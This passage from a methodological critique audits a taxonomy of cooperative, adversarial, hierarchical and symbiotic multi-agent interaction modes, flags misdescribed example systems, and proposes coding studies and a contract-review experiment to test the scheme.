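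Four multi-agent systems appear in both the text and the table. The table describes all four as cooperative, while the text puts only DERA and RoCo in that mode and the other two in the other mode. Treating the text and the table as two coders gives an observed agreement of 50%. Chance agreement is also 50% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0), so kappa is 0. Four systems are far too few for a serious estimate, and the table's phrases are brief descriptions rather than formal labels. But these examples would do little to help a reader learn the difference between the two modes.

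The next table compares the text's descriptions of seven systems with the titles of the original papers and with information from the older survey by Xi and colleagues. The last column applies the definitions of the four modes to each system.

| System | Mode and description in the text | The system itself | Mode by definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DERA** | Cooperative: agents learn specialised roles in a team | Agents improve a language model's text through dialogue | Cooperative, if neither agent has the final say |
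| **RoCo** | Cooperative: agents coordinate by role | Robots discuss a task before they act | Cooperative |
| **ChatEval** | Adversarial: debate tests the quality of agents' dialogue | A panel of agents debates the quality of a text | Adversarial as a debate, cooperative by rank and goal |
| **MAD** | Adversarial: simulated disputes make behaviour more diverse | Two agents argue before a judge to encourage divergent thinking | Adversarial as a debate, but the debaters are equals |
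| **PEER** | Hierarchical: human examples guide the model | A collaborative writing assistant | Hierarchical or symbiotic, depending on who directs the writing |
| **LISSA** | Hierarchical: a companion for elderly users | A conversation coach for teenagers with autism | Unclear, since a coach guides the person |
| **SAPIEN** | Symbiotic: humans and agents reason about physical tasks | Virtual characters that display emotions | Unclear, since showing emotion involves no joint decision |

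RoCo fits its assigned cell without qualification, and DERA probably does too. The two debate systems meet one part of the adversarial definition but fail another. The three human-agent systems either could move to a different cell or have no obvious one. Cicero, the eighth system in the text, has the further problem that its partners are also its rivals.

Some of the descriptions are wrong. LISSA's original title names teenagers with autism, not elderly people. "Decentralized emergent role allocation" matches the letters of DERA, but the original title expands the name to "dialog-enabled resolving agents". The text describes RoCo as "role-based" coordination using language models, while the table lists its basis as a form of reinforcement learning. These errors suggest that some descriptions came from the systems' names rather than from the papers.

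Mistakes about examples don't refute a scheme, and all eight examples could be replaced with better ones. But given the audit's results, Liu and colleagues haven't shown that even they can apply their scheme consistently. The definitions are partly to blame, because ChatEval and MAD would be hard to place even if they were described accurately. A coder could call them adversarial based on contest or cooperative based on rank.

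### A study that would test the scheme

A fair test would start with a sample not chosen to fit the modes. Researchers could draw 400 interactions at random from the records of coding teams, customer service, negotiations and research assistants, without searching for words such as "cooperative" or "partnership". Each case should cover a single task, because a relation can change between tasks. The people classifying the cases would also need the agents' instructions and permissions, since a transcript may not show that a participant had the right to overrule another but never used it.

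Coders who had no part in designing the scheme would then classify the cases. Half the coders would use the four modes, plus "none fits" and "cannot tell". The other half would answer separate questions about whether a human takes part, who has authority, and whether the parties' goals are shared, opposed or mixed. With 400 cases, a kappa of 0.72 would have a margin of error of about 0.05. The researchers should report kappa for each mode as well as overall. They should also state in advance how many cases may fit no mode before they count the scheme as incomplete, and one in ten would be a reasonable limit.

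A third group, unaware of the scheme, would rate the same interactions on 20 or 30 features, such as who can end the exchange, who benefits from the result and who knows more. If equality and conflict emerged as separate dimensions, as they did for human relationships, combining them in one row of the grid would be a mistake. The grid would gain support it now lacks if raters consistently saw opposed agents as unequal.

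To test how well the grid predicts results, pairs of agents could answer contract questions with known answers under four arrangements. The two agents would have either the same assignment or opposed ones, and in half the pairs of each kind, one agent could reject the other's work. Everything else would stay the same, including the model, the documents, the computing budget and the number of revisions. The grid names only two of these arrangements, equals with a shared goal and unequal opponents. Suppose opposed assignments raise accuracy by 6 points and authority lowers it by 2. Someone who compared only the two named arrangements would see a gain of 4 points, credit it to adversarial interaction, and miss the 6-point gain from debate between equals.

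Repeating the experiment with a person in place of one agent would show whether equality works the same way between people and agents as it does among agents. The power to reject work might help when a person has it but do harm when an agent does.

To test whether the taxonomies are useful, researchers could ask teams of designers to plan an agent system for reviewing contracts. Some teams would get the four modes, some the separate questions about authority and goals, and some neither. The researchers would run each design on contracts with hidden problems, such as a clause that lifts a liability cap set 24 clauses earlier, and count how many of Wang and colleagues' 12 failures each team had planned for. A team that knew the four modes might choose a hierarchical partnership and feel safe because a lawyer was in charge. A team given the question about authority might check whether the lawyer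 could stop the agent.
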